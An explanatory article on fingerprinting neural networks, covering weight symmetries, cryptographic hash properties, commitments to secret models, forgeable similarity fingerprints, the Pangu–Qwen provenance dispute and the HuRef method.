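# One-way fingerprints for neural networks, and whether a model can be regenerated without its training data and process

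## What is a fingerprint of a neural network, and what would it mean to regenerate the model?

A fingerprint of a neural network is a short value that someone computes from the network and compares with a reference value to check which network they have. The idea comes from cryptography, where people read a few dozen characters to each other over the telephone instead of comparing two long encryption keys digit by digit. Fingerprints save even more work with neural networks, which may contain billions of numbers. If a laboratory publishes a fingerprint but keeps the model private, one worry is how much of the model the fingerprint reveals. That depends on what goes into the fingerprint and what counts as recovering the model, and both require explaining what a trained model is.

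### Weights, architecture and training

A neural network passes data through layers of simple processing units called neurons, and its weights are the strengths of the connections between neurons (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) describes how a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds a constant for each neuron (the bias, usually counted among the weights), and applies a fixed non-linear operation. A common choice for that operation is ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The network's architecture specifies how many layers it has, how wide they are, and which operations it applies in which order. The architecture and weights together determine what the network computes.

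A model with one billion 16-bit weights has a weight file of 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes, while a few pages of code can describe its architecture. Nearly everything that distinguishes the model from others of the same design is therefore in the weight file.

Training finds the weights. It starts from random numbers and repeats one small step many thousands of times: take a batch of examples, measure how wrong the network's outputs are on them (the loss), work out for each weight which way a small change would lower the loss (the gradient), and move every weight slightly in that direction. With θ for the weights, B for the batch, L for the loss on one example and η for the step size, or learning rate, the step is

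θ(new) = θ(old) − (η / |B|) · Σ ∇L(example),

where the sum runs over the examples in B. Each step begins where the previous one ended, so the starting point and the order of the data both leave their mark on the result. A random number generator supplies them, and the number that starts the generator, the seed, fixes its whole sequence.

Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained small language models for 143,000 steps and kept 154 checkpoints from each run. On the same schedule, the billion-weight model would produce 308 gigabytes of checkpoints. The *Glossary* of the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) also counts the weights of intermediate checkpoints and fine-tuned models as model weights, so "the weights of the model" can mean any of many files.

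The recipe of a training run consists of its code, data and their order, settings, seeds, software and hardware, and an instance is the particular set of weights that the run produces. Few developers publish a full recipe, but the Allen Institute for AI is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the release of a family of language models with every stage, checkpoint, data point and software dependency included. The 32-billion-weight model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 processors, which the paper prices at $2.75 million. The main phase ran for about nine and a half days on 512 processors and then for 35 days on 1,024, with crashes and restarts. The next stage consisted of two parallel runs whose weights the team merged. Anyone who wanted to reproduce the identical file would presumably have to repeat all of this.

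Changing only the seed produces another instance. Van der Wal and colleagues used ten seeds at each of five model sizes, which gave them fifty instances. Those of the same size mostly scored alike but agreed only moderately on individual answers.

### Different weights, the same function

Two different sets of weights can also compute exactly the same thing. Consider a toy network that takes one number x, feeds it to two hidden neurons (hidden because they lie between input and output) and adds up what they produce:

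y = 3 · ReLU(2x) + 5 · ReLU(−x).

The network's weight file lists the two incoming weights, 2 and −1, and then the two outgoing weights, 3 and 5. For x = 4 the neurons produce 8 and 0, so y is 24; for x = −4 they produce 0 and 4, so y is 20. If we swap the two neurons, moving each one's incoming and outgoing weights together, the file becomes −1, 2, 5, 3. The network then computes 5 · ReLU(−x) + 3 · ReLU(2x), which is the same sum in a different order, so every output is unchanged. The outgoing weights have to move too, because if we swapped only the incoming weights, x = 4 would give 40.

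This is permutation symmetry. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the rule for a hidden layer of any width. If neuron j has incoming weights w_j, bias b_j and outgoing weights a_j, and σ is the non-linear operation, then for any reordering π

Σ a_π(j) · σ(w_π(j) · x + b_π(j)) = Σ a_j · σ(w_j · x + b_j).

A layer of 1,000 neurons has 1,000! orderings, a number with 2,568 digits, and each of them generally gives a different file. (The equality is exact on paper. A computer that rounds after every addition may get a slightly different last digit when it adds many terms in another order.)

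*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) traces the observation to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990 and collects many other ways to change a network's weights without changing its outputs. With ReLU, one can double a neuron's incoming weight and halve its outgoing one, which turns the toy file into 4, −1, 1.5, 5 and again leaves every output unchanged. In transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, one can swap whole attention heads (parallel components that weigh which parts of the input matter) without changing the outputs.

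Depending on the architecture, networks that compute the same function may differ by more than such symmetries. Under known conditions, two tanh networks that compute the same function have the same weights up to reordering and sign flips. ReLU networks can differ in other ways. For example, a neuron with weight 0 and bias 0 and a neuron with weight 0 and bias −1 both output zero for every input, but no reordering or rescaling turns one into the other.

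### What goes into a fingerprint

The strictest kind of fingerprint, an exact fingerprint, is a cryptographic hash of the weight file, so it depends only on the file's bits. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a file of any length into 256 bits. For the billion-weight model, the hash is 62.5 million times smaller than the file. Changing one bit of one weight produces a completely different hash. Researchers already use hashes to identify the models they worked with. For example, *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) pins every downloaded model to a snapshot hash. One of these models, OLMo-2-1B, is a real counterpart of the running example. The paper uses a chain of five of its checkpoints, from the base model through successive rounds of further training.

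An exact fingerprint can't identify a model that someone has altered, even slightly. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that each transformation of a model requires a new hash and signature. Fine-tuning, which means further training on other data, changes the hash. Quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, also changes it. At 4 bits, the example model would shrink to roughly half a gigabyte. Even swapping two neurons changes the hash, although the network behaves as before.

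A similarity fingerprint is meant to survive such changes. Many are statistics of the weights, or invariants, which are quantities that stay the same when the weights change in certain ways. The toy network has a simple invariant, found by multiplying each neuron's incoming weight by its outgoing weight and sorting the results. This gives −5 and 6 for the original, swapped and rescaled files. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods used on full-scale models. One of them, HuRef, builds quantities that remain stable when the weights are reordered, and another correlates layer-by-layer statistics of two models' attention weights. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that also uses only the stored weights, without running the model. Some methods need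 both the model's internals and test inputs, because they compare activity inside the network while it processes the inputs. All these methods measure a degree of resemblance, so Liu and colleagues treat a match as probabilistic evidence rather than a cryptographic guarantee.

A network's answers to chosen inputs can serve as a fingerprint, which an examiner can take without the weight file. *FBI* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) tests this on more than 1,000 image classifiers, made up of 35 standard networks and modified versions of them. The examiner first records how every known network labels a pool of ordinary photographs. To identify a hidden network, the examiner submits the photograph whose label should eliminate the most candidates, discards the networks that disagree with the answer, and repeats. Many networks could be identified with fewer than three photographs, provided the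 examiner already knew them. For an unfamiliar variant, *FBI* measures how similar its answers are to those of known networks, and can often name the family it comes from. Liu and colleagues note that language models are harder to fingerprint this way, because their answers also depend on random sampling and on instructions the operator places before the user's question.

A watermark differs from a fingerprint, although the literature mixes up the two words. The owner puts a watermark into the model on purpose, for instance by training it to give a peculiar reply to a secret trigger phrase, and later uses the secret to test for the mark. Taking a fingerprint leaves the model unchanged. Liu and colleagues make this distinction and complain that the same trigger technique is called "instructional fingerprinting" in one paper and "backdoor watermarking" in another. *Copyright Protection for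 Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier survey, calls both fingerprinting and separates "intrinsic" from "invasive" kinds. The narrower use of "fingerprint" seems preferable, because a watermark exists only if someone planned ahead and kept a secret, whereas a fingerprint can be taken from any model, including one whose maker never thought about identification.

### Same bits, same function, same skill

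Regenerating a model can mean three things. The first is reproducing the same bits, in an identical 2-gigabyte file with an identical hash. The second is reproducing the same function, with a network that gives the original's output for every possible input, whatever its weights. The third is reproducing the same skill, with a network that does the job equally well but may make different mistakes.

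Jagielski and colleagues drew up much the same scale for attackers who try to copy a model by querying it. They dismiss the exact copy as a strawman, because an attacker cannot learn from a network's answers how its neurons are ordered or how its weights are scaled. At most, the attacker can identify the set of networks that behave identically. A functionally equivalent copy Ô of a model O satisfies Ô(x) = O(x) for all x. Next on the scale is fidelity, the probability that the copy and the original give the same answer, right or wrong, to an input drawn from a stated distribution. Last is task accuracy, which measures only how often the copy gives the correct answer.

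Two classifiers can be equally accurate and still disagree on many questions. If each is right on 90 percent of questions and they never get the same one wrong, they disagree on 20 percent. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the copier had the complete training data and the training settings, yet agreement with the original reached only 93.4 percent.

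The three also differ in how easy they are to check. Comparing hashes is enough to check for the same bits, and a good benchmark is enough to check for the same skill. Checking for the same function is harder. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard even with both sets of weights in hand, so probably no method is fast for every pair of networks. In practice, a claim of equal function rests on a known symmetry, as in the toy example, or on a finite number of tests.

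### Matching a fingerprint and recovering a model

Whether someone can match a fingerprint without having the model is a separate question from whether they can recover the model from it. Swapping two neurons in the billion-weight model preserves everything it can do but makes it fail the hash check. A table of the expected answers to fifty test questions passes a check based on those questions, even though it contains no network. A different network can also match the toy network's sorted products. Changing the weights of the toy network's first neuron from 2 and 3 to −2 and −3 keeps the product at 6, but the output for x = 4 drops from 24 to 0.

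A model cannot be recovered from an exact fingerprint alone, because a 256-bit hash is too short to encode 16 billion arbitrary bits. The hash could at most confirm a candidate produced another way, for example by running the training recipe again. The security of the hash function determines whether anyone can construct a matching file, useful or not.

Which of these questions matters depends on who is relying on the fingerprint. Someone downloading weights wants to know that they have the same bits and not a counterfeit. *Caleta* (2026), which describes a tool for documenting local runs of language models, stresses that comparing hashes is only as reliable as the way the expected hash was obtained. Often the downloaded file is also different from the one the developer signed. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of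 quantized models and found that none recorded enough about how its files were made for an outsider to rebuild them bit for bit. In a trial on four repositories, they supplied two missing details, a compiler setting and, for some models, the precision used for each block of weights, and then reproduced seven of eight files exactly.

An auditor who has a model of uncertain origin needs to answer "What model is this?" and determine how it has been modified since its release, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). An exact hash settles both questions only if the file is unaltered, so the auditor also needs similarity fingerprints and sometimes evidence about the training run.

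A model owner who suspects theft is in a comparable position, but each kind of error has more serious consequences. The owner may accuse an innocent competitor if the fingerprint matches too easily, or miss a thief who fine-tuned the model a little if the fingerprint matches too rarely. Owners who keep their weights secret also have to consider whether someone could recover the model from a published fingerprint, because any fingerprint contains information about the model.

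The user of a remote service can't examine the model's file and has only the service's responses to queries as evidence. *AdaptPrint* (2026) calls this the black-box setting, in contrast to the white-box setting, where the user can inspect the weights and internal activity. A user who pays for a large model and suspects that a cheaper one is answering can compare the responses with those of the advertised model. But the operator controls the responses, and an operator who recognizes the test questions can send them to the large model and everything else to the cheaper one.

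## Why must a fingerprint meant to establish trust be hard to invert?

Trusting a model because its fingerprint matches means assuming that nobody could easily have produced the match some other way. Preventing such forgery is one reason to want a fingerprint that is hard to invert, and keeping an unreleased model secret is another. A fingerprint can achieve one without the other. For example, publishing the whole weight file as the fingerprint would make forgery impossible, because only the same file would match, but the model would no longer be secret. A laboratory could reveal nothing about its models by giving them all the fingerprint zero, but then every model would match.

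A cryptographic hash is supposed to do both jobs in 256 bits. Cryptographers define what this requires using games in which a challenger sets a problem and an adversary tries to solve it.

### One-way functions

A function f is one-way if it is easy to compute but hard to invert. In the game that defines "hard", the challenger draws a random input x of n bits and gives the adversary f(x). The adversary can be any efficient program, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and it may use random numbers. It replies with an input x′ and wins if f(x′) = f(x). The function is one-way if an efficient program can compute it and every efficient adversary A has

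Pr[f(A(f(x))) = f(x)] < 1/n^c

for every constant c, once n is large enough.

The adversary wins by finding any preimage, meaning any input with the right output, even if it isn't x. An adversary who can't find any preimage can't find x either, so one-wayness protects against both forgery and recovery.

SHA-256 always produces 256 bits, so a definition that lets n grow doesn't quite fit it. In *Cryptographic Hash-Function Basics*, Rogaway and Shrimpton (2004) instead measure how likely an adversary is to win within a given running time. They also have the challenger draw the hash function at random from a family of similar ones.

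### Impostors, swaps and prepared pairs

In the preimage resistance game for a hash function H, the challenger draws a weight file M at random and gives the adversary Y = H(M). The adversary wins by finding any file M′ for which H(M′) = Y. Suppose a laboratory publishes the hash of a model that it has tested and plans to release next month. If H is not preimage resistant, someone who has never seen the model can make a file with that hash and post it early. Everyone who checks the file against the hash will accept it as the laboratory's model.

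In the game for second-preimage resistance, the adversary receives M and must find a different file M′ with H(M′) = H(M). If this is feasible, someone can swap an audited model for another with the same hash. For example, after an auditor examines a file and publishes its hash, the company that hosts the download could replace the file with one that contains a hidden flaw. When the weights are public, everyone already has M, so preimage resistance offers no protection against a swap.

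The definition of collision resistance gives the adversary the most freedom. The challenger supplies only the hash function, and the adversary wins by producing any two different files M and M′ with H(M) = H(M′). A dishonest developer who can do this can prepare two models with the same fingerprint, send the harmless one to the auditor and deploy the other. This works even if the auditor makes no mistake, because the published hash is correct for both files.

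A brute-force search for two files with the same hash can be limited to working models, because many small changes to a weight file barely affect how the model behaves. Flipping the last bit of a 16-bit weight usually alters it only slightly, so the developer can pick 128 weights in the harmless model and flip or keep the last bit of each. This gives 2^128 versions that behave almost alike. Doing the same with the harmful model gives another 2^128 versions, and so 2^256 pairs of one harmless and one harmful version. On average, one of those pairs will share a 256-bit hash, and only the amount of computation required keeps the developer from finding it.

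The three properties are related. A second preimage is also a collision, so a hash function that resists collisions resists second preimages too. Rogaway and Shrimpton prove that a function that resists second preimages and also compresses its input heavily must resist inversion. Suppose someone had a program that inverts H. We could draw a random file M, hash it and give the program only the hash. The program can't tell M from the other files with that hash, so if there are any others, it returns a file other than M at least half the time. That file is a second preimage. For inputs of m bits and outputs of n bits, this gives

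Adv(preimage) ≤ 2 · Adv(second preimage) + 2^(n − m),

where Adv is the adversary's probability of winning and the bound allows slightly more running time for the second-preimage attack. The last term covers files that share their hash with no other file. For the 2-gigabyte weight file it is 2^(256 − 16,000,000,000), which is as good as zero.

A hash function can be hard to invert and still allow second preimages. Rogaway and Shrimpton show this by changing a secure hash function so that it ignores the last bit of its input. The new function is still hard to invert, but anyone who has a file can flip its last bit to get a different file with the same hash. Similarly, if a laboratory hashed only half of its model's weights to save time, anyone could alter the other half without changing the fingerprint.

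These games draw M at random, but a trained weight file is not random. Rogaway and Shrimpton therefore also consider a stricter game in which the adversary can choose M, but must do so before the challenger draws the hash function from its family. Collision resistance implies security in this game as well. An auditor can take a similar precaution by receiving the file first, then drawing a random value, putting it in front of the file and hashing the two together. This makes any colliding pair of models prepared in advance useless. The random value has to go in front because SHA-256 reads a file from beginning to end, so if two files had already collided before the random value, they would still collide after it. Dang (2012), in *Recommendation for Applications Using Approved Hash Algorithms*, a guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists this general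 idea as randomized hashing.

### How much work an attack takes

A generic attack works on any hash function by trying inputs and comparing outputs. If SHA-256 has no exploitable structure, each file an attacker tries has a 1 in 2^256 chance of matching a given hash, so finding a preimage takes about 2^256 attempts.

Collisions take far fewer attempts to find, because each new file can match any earlier one. A set of q files contains q(q − 1)/2 pairs. With a one-byte fingerprint, which has 256 possible values, 20 files make 190 pairs, and a match is more likely than not. With a 256-bit fingerprint, about 2^128 files make 2^255 pairs, which is enough for a good chance of a match. Dang accordingly rates SHA-256 at 256 bits of strength against preimages and 128 bits against collisions, where N bits of strength means that an attack takes 2^N operations.

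Both numbers are far out of reach. A machine that computed a trillion trillion hashes per second would need about 11 million years for 2^128 of them and nearly 4 × 10^45 years for 2^256. (A large quantum computer could in theory reduce the preimage search to about 2^128 steps.)

Second preimages are somewhat easier to find for long files. SHA-256 reads its input in blocks of 512 bits and updates a 256-bit internal state after each one. Hashing a long file therefore produces many internal states, and an attacker who reaches any one of them with different data can copy the rest of the file from there, provided the total length stays the same. According to Dang, the strength for a message of 2^k blocks is about 256 − k bits, or 232 bits for a one-gigabyte file. The 2-gigabyte weight file has 31.25 million blocks, or about 2^24.9, which leaves roughly 231 bits. This is still far more than the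 128 bits that protect against collisions.

Shortening a hash has a much larger effect. In Dang's example, a SHA-256 value cut to its first 96 bits has only 48 bits of strength against collisions. Comparing only the first few characters of two hashes has the same effect as shortening them.

### Why the hash cannot contain the model

There are 2^16,000,000,000 possible files of the running example's size and only 2^256 hash values. On average,

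2^16,000,000,000 / 2^256 = 2^(16,000,000,000 − 256)

files share each value, a number with about 4.8 billion digits. A program that sees only the hash can produce at most 2^256 different answers, one per hash value, so it must fail for nearly every possible file. Even a device that returned a random file with the right hash would almost certainly return noise.

Many files share each hash value even if we count only working models. The neurons in a 1,000-neuron layer can be reordered in 1,000! ways without changing what the model does, which gives about 2^8,529 files. A 256-bit hash has 2^256 possible values, so an average of about 2^8,273 of these files share each one. Other working copies of the model with the published hash therefore almost certainly exist. Nobody knows how to find one without already having the model, and even with the model, finding one is a second-preimage problem.

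A hash can discard almost all of a file's information without being one-way. Suppose a laboratory cuts the weight file into 62.5 million pieces of 256 bits and combines them with the XOR operation, which adds bits without carrying. The result is also 256 bits long, and exactly 2^(16,000,000,000 − 256) files share each value. An attacker can forge a match by taking any model of the right size, keeping every piece but the last, and calculating the last piece that gives the right result. Only the sixteen weights in that piece change. The original file is as unrecoverable from this value as from a SHA-256 hash, because on average the same number of files share each one, but the XOR value is useless as evidence. With SHA-256, nobody knows how to calculate the change that would produce a desired hash.

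### Guessing the model

The counting argument covers all possible files, but the model behind a particular hash often comes from a much smaller set. Suppose a company publishes the hash of the secret model inside its product, and the model is an unmodified public download. A competitor can hash every plausible public file and compare the results with the published hash. At one gigabyte per second, hashing a million 2-gigabyte candidates takes about 23 days. A match would identify the model, since the chance that any of a million wrong candidates has the same hash is below 1 in 10^71.

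Preimage resistance only protects an input chosen at random from an enormous set. Even a preimage-resistant plain hash therefore can't conceal which of a few known models someone has, because anyone with those models can hash each one and compare. Stolen password files have the same weakness, since the hash function may be sound but people choose passwords that others can guess.

Outsiders can also recover a model they have never seen by guessing. Suppose they know the entire training recipe except the seed, and that the training run repeats exactly, which many runs do not. They can then train with each possible seed and compare the hash of the resulting weights with the original's. If the hashes match, they have the same weights, bit for bit.

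The cost of guessing the seed depends on how many seeds are plausible and how much each run costs. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values. At $2.75 million per run, the price of training the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model, trying half of them would cost about $5.9 quadrillion. But if the developer always picks a seed between 0 and 9, a guesser needs at most ten runs, which would cost $27.5 million. A developer could also accidentally make guessing much cheaper. Publishing the hash of an early checkpoint lets a guesser stop each run at that point, and publishing the hash of the random starting weights lets a guesser test a seed without any training. If the same seed also sets the order of the data, one full run with the correct seed then regenerates the model.

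### Committing to a model without revealing it

A developer can prevent this kind of guessing by adding a secret random value. Let W be the weight file and r a string of 256 random bits. The developer publishes

c = H(r ‖ W),

where ‖ means that one string follows directly after the other. This is a commitment to W. To open it later, the developer reveals r and W, and anyone with both can recompute the hash and compare it with c. Until then, someone who suspects that W is a particular public model can't test the suspicion, because each of the 2^256 possible values of r would give a different hash to try. The value has to be long as well as random. A 20-bit r would add only about a million attempts for each candidate.

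The commitment also binds the developer to W. To open c as a different model W′, the developer would need a value r′ such that H(r′ ‖ W′) = H(r ‖ W), which is a collision. (Everyone must agree on the length of r in advance, so that nobody can later dispute where r ends and the weights begin.) Because the developer chooses both r and W, H must be collision resistant, not just second-preimage resistant.

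None of the three games guarantees that W stays hidden. A function that copies out the first half of its input and hashes only the second half is hard to invert as a whole, since the adversary would still have to invert the hash, but it reveals half of the input. A laboratory that wants secrecy therefore has to assume more about SHA-256 than preimage resistance. The usual assumption is that its output looks random to anyone who doesn't know r.

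Opening the commitment ends this protection. Once r is public, anyone can test candidate models by hashing each one with r, just as they could with a plain hash. If the developer opens the commitment privately to an auditor, the auditor has to keep r confidential too. Commitments are also less convenient for identifying models. Two commitments to the same model with different random values look unrelated, so a user can't tell from them that the model is the same. For weights that are already public, a plain hash is better, because there is no secret to protect and users need a value they can check themselves.

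### What the hardness rests on

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also establish that P ≠ NP, a major open conjecture in computer science. The conjecture roughly means that some problems with easily checked solutions have no efficient method for finding them. Inverting a one-way function would be such a problem, since anyone can check a proposed preimage by computing the function. Proving P ≠ NP might still not be enough to show that one-way functions exist, because it would only guarantee that some cases are hard, whereas a one-way function has to be hard to invert for typical inputs.

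Collision resistance is also hard to define for a single fixed function. SHA-256 has more possible inputs than outputs, so collisions must exist, and so must a short program that prints one. Rogaway (2006) points out in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* that an efficient collision-finding program exists for any such function, even if no human can write it down. Formal definitions therefore draw the function from a family, so that no single stored collision works for every function in it. In practice, calling SHA-256 collision resistant means that nobody is known to have found a collision or a feasible way to find one.

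Some hash functions that were once trusted have since proved weaker than expected. Finding a collision for MD5, an older hash function, now takes seconds on an ordinary computer. For its successor SHA-1, the best published attack takes about 2^61 operations rather than the 2^80 expected from its length. According to NIST's *Hash Functions*, the institute deprecated SHA-1 in 2011 and disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013. Preimage resistance has weakened much less. A theoretical preimage attack on MD5 from 2009 takes about 2^123 operations, close to the 2^128 needed for brute force. So an MD5 fingerprint would not protect against a dishonest developer who prepares two models with the same fingerprint, but an outsider who has only the fingerprint would still find it very hard to forge a match.

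Cryptographers test SHA-256 by attacking versions that mix each block in fewer than the full 64 steps. From 2013 until 2026, no collision attack went beyond 31 steps. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) then described a theoretical attack on 37 steps in *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search*. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) achieved practical collision attacks on 35 steps in *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2*. A preprint from June, *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps*, describes a 38-step attack on SHA-256 that would take about 2^104 operations (the 39 steps in its title refer to the related function SHA-512). For preimage attacks, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the record from 45 steps to 47 in *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks*, also only in theory.

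None of these attacks threatens the full 64 steps, and each additional step tends to make an attack much harder. But after more than a decade without change, the collision record advanced by seven steps within a few months, so the remaining margin may not be permanent.

AI systems have also started to contribute to this kind of research. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and an improved attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher. Security Affairs' *Claude Mythos Shows AI Can Outpace Human Cryptography Research* adds that the same work produced limited, preliminary improvements in attacks on the hash functions SHA-1 and Poseidon. In late November 2026, rumors spread that an AI system had broken RSA, a widely used encryption method. Metz's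 *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* explains that Anthropic then announced a theoretical weakness in a different kind of encryption, with no practical consequences for current systems. None of these reports describes an attack on the full SHA-256. But some of the AI-assisted discoveries were not yet public when Shukla and Lee wrote about them in *Crypto's crisis of faith deepens as AI threatens to crack Bitcoin's code*, so outsiders can't rule out much.

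A laboratory that expects people to rely on its fingerprints for many years can reduce the risk of forgery with little effort by publishing two hashes of each weight file, one made with SHA-256 and one with SHA3-256. NIST approves both functions, which have different internal designs. A forger would need a single file that matches both hashes, so breaking one function would not be enough.

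## Can a fingerprint survive fine-tuning and still be hard to forge?

Fine-tuning a model changes its exact fingerprint, so the two no longer match. A similarity fingerprint instead gives related models nearby values, and a verifier accepts any value close enough to the reference. This tolerance also makes forgery easier, because more values pass. Suppose a fingerprint has 256 bits and the verifier accepts up to 80 wrong ones. If the bits of an unrelated model's fingerprint were coin tosses, its chance of passing would be about 1 in a billion, compared with 1 in 2^256 if the verifier required an exact match. The tolerance therefore reduces the strength against forgery from 256 bits to about 30.

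A forger may need far fewer than a billion attempts. With SHA-256, the forger learns nothing from a failed attempt, because an almost correct file has a hash no closer to the target than any other file's. But a similarity fingerprint changes gradually with the weights, so a forger can keep the changes that bring it closer to the target. Some are so simple that a forger can match them without searching.

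### Random weights with the right fingerprint

Suppose the fingerprint of a network is the standard deviation of each layer's weights, which measures how widely they spread around their average. For n weights w with average m, it is

s = √( Σ (w − m)² / n ).

The first layer of the toy network has weights 2 and −1. Their average is 0.5 and each lies 1.5 away from it, so s is 1.5. The second layer has weights 3 and 5, so its s is 1. The fingerprint is therefore (1.5, 1).

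A forger who knows only these two numbers can draw random weights and stretch them to fit. Say the draws for the first layer are 0.2 and −0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Multiplying both by 5 gives 1 and −2, whose standard deviation is 1.5. For the second layer, the draws −0.5 and 0.5 need a factor of 2 and become −1 and 1. The forged network is

y = −1 · ReLU(x) + 1 · ReLU(−2x),

and its fingerprint is exactly (1.5, 1). But for x = 4 it outputs −4 where the original outputs 24, and for x = −4 it outputs 8 instead of 20.

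The same trick works on the full billion-weight model. Suppose it has 24 layers of about 40 million weights each, and a laboratory publishes the standard deviation of each layer's weights. Random numbers drawn using those standard deviations would typically match each published value to within about 0.01 percent, and rescaling them removes most of the remaining difference. The result is an untrained network, much like the random weights from which training starts.

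The forger has inverted the fingerprint, because finding any weights that produce it is enough to break one-wayness. But the forger has not regenerated the model, because twenty-four numbers cannot determine a billion weights. Whether someone could resample a working network from much richer statistics is a harder question. A verifier who runs the forged network will immediately see that it produces nonsense, so the forgery is mainly a danger when the weights stay secret and the verifier sees only the fingerprint. When the verifier can run both models and both work, the remaining worry is that independently trained models might have matching fingerprints by chance.

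### Layer statistics and the Pangu dispute

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, test whether one language model descends from another by comparing the standard deviations of their attention matrices. Each layer of a transformer has four of these matrices. The query and key matrices determine which parts of the text influence each other, and the value and output matrices determine what information passes between them. The method computes the standard deviation of the entries in each matrix, which gives four sequences of numbers per model, each running from the first layer to the last. It then shifts and rescales each sequence to have average 0 and standard deviation 1, so that only the shape of its curve matters. If one model has fewer layers, the method stretches its curves by interpolation. The final step is to compute the correlation between the two models'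 corresponding curves, where 1 means they have the same shape.

Yoon and colleagues checked known cases of further training and found that the curves changed little. For example, Nvidia's fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B had almost the same curves as Meta's original. Among twelve models from various families, most correlations were between 0.3 and 0.7.

Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B stood out, with an average correlation of 0.927, ranging from 0.867 for the query matrices to 0.973 for the output matrices. Yoon and colleagues concluded that Huawei had probably derived its model from Alibaba's by upcycling, which means copying a trained model's weights into a larger model with many parallel sub-networks and then training it further. A day after the analysis appeared on GitHub, Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied that it had built the model by further training another manufacturer's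 model, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The Decoder reports that someone later deleted the analysis from GitHub, although an archived copy survives.

Critics also pointed to a copyright notice of Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for TMTPost. The notice suggests that Huawei reused code, but it doesn't show that Huawei reused weights. The lab did not dispute reusing code. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab said it had referenced other open-source code in line with the relevant standards.

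Correlations within the Qwen family reached 0.9, which Yoon and colleagues attribute to shared infrastructure and training methods. If similar methods can produce 0.9, a correlation of 0.927 does not rule out an independent origin. Yoon and colleagues call a chance match extremely unlikely but give no false-match rate.

In *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the method on models whose history they knew, counting a similarity above 0.8 as a match. Two models that had started from different random weights scored 0.950, while a model and its real descendant, which had been trained further on computer code, scored only 0.489. These were small networks with 12 layers, and Yoon and colleagues warn that their method may not work below a billion weights. Even so, a false match at 0.950 makes it hard to treat 0.927 as proof. That score is still a good reason to compare the two models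 behind it more closely, which anyone can do because both are public.

*Who Built This Model?* (2026) makes a related criticism of fingerprints that reduce weights to coarse summaries. It uses the overall magnitudes in each matrix to tell model families apart, and adds the directions in which the matrices act to distinguish closely related models.

### HuRef: invariants, a picture and a proof

*HuRef* (2023) starts from the direction of a model's weights. All the weights, written as one long list, can be treated as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows align, and is 100 percent for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Models fine-tuned from LLaMA-7B scored above 99 percent against it, while independently trained models of the same size scored below 2 percent. When the researchers forced the direction to change during fine-tuning,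 the model's average benchmark score fell from about 62 percent to about 33 percent, close to guessing.

Reordering neurons changes the direction without any loss of ability, so before comparing directions, *HuRef* multiplies matrices together in a way that cancels the reordering. The toy network's products, 6 and −5, likewise add up to 1 in either order.

Attention matrices need a longer product. Let E contain the embeddings of some chosen tokens, one per row. (A token is a word or part of a word, and its embedding is the list of numbers that represents it inside the model.) With Q and K for the query and key matrices and ᵀ for exchanging rows and columns, the invariant is

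E · Q · Kᵀ · Eᵀ.

Suppose someone reorders the embedding's dimensions with a matrix P and transforms the query and key matrices with an invertible matrix C so that the outputs stay the same. E becomes EP, Q becomes PᵀQC, and Kᵀ becomes C⁻¹KᵀP. The new product is

(EP)(PᵀQC)(C⁻¹KᵀP)(PᵀEᵀ) = E · Q · Kᵀ · Eᵀ,

because PPᵀ and CC⁻¹ cancel. Two similar products cover the value and output matrices and the ordinary neuron layers. *HuRef* computes all three for the last two layers, using rare tokens because further training affects them least.

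The invariants reveal a lot about the weights, so the owner of a secret model doesn't publish them. Instead, a small neural network condenses them into 512 numbers, and an image generator turns those numbers into a picture of a dog. Both steps turn similar inputs into similar outputs, so related models get similar pictures. The pictures for LLaMA and its descendants, for example, all appear to show the same Croatian sheepdog.

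Outsiders can't recompute the picture without the weights, so a dishonest owner could publish any dog picture undetected. *HuRef* therefore adds a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The owner publishes a commitment to the weights, computes the invariants and the picture, and then publishes a proof, which anyone can check, that the committed weights produce that picture. To check that the owner is running the committed model, users can ask for further proofs that its answers come from the committed weights.

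The proof shows that the owner calculated the picture correctly, but not that the match is hard to forge. As with the toy network's products, a different network can have the same invariants, and someone who constructed full-size weights to fit a chosen picture could produce an equally valid proof. The picture also reveals more than a commitment does, because outsiders can generate pictures of all public models and see which model a secret one resembles.

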